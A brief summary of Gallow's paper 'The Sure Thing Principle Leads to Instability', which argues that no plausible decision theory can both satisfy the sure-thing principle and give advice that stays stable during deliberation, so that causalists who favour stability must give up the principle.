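In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory can both satisfy the sure-thing principle and give advice that stays the same while the agent makes up her mind. He favours stable advice and thinks that causalists who want it must give up the principle as well.
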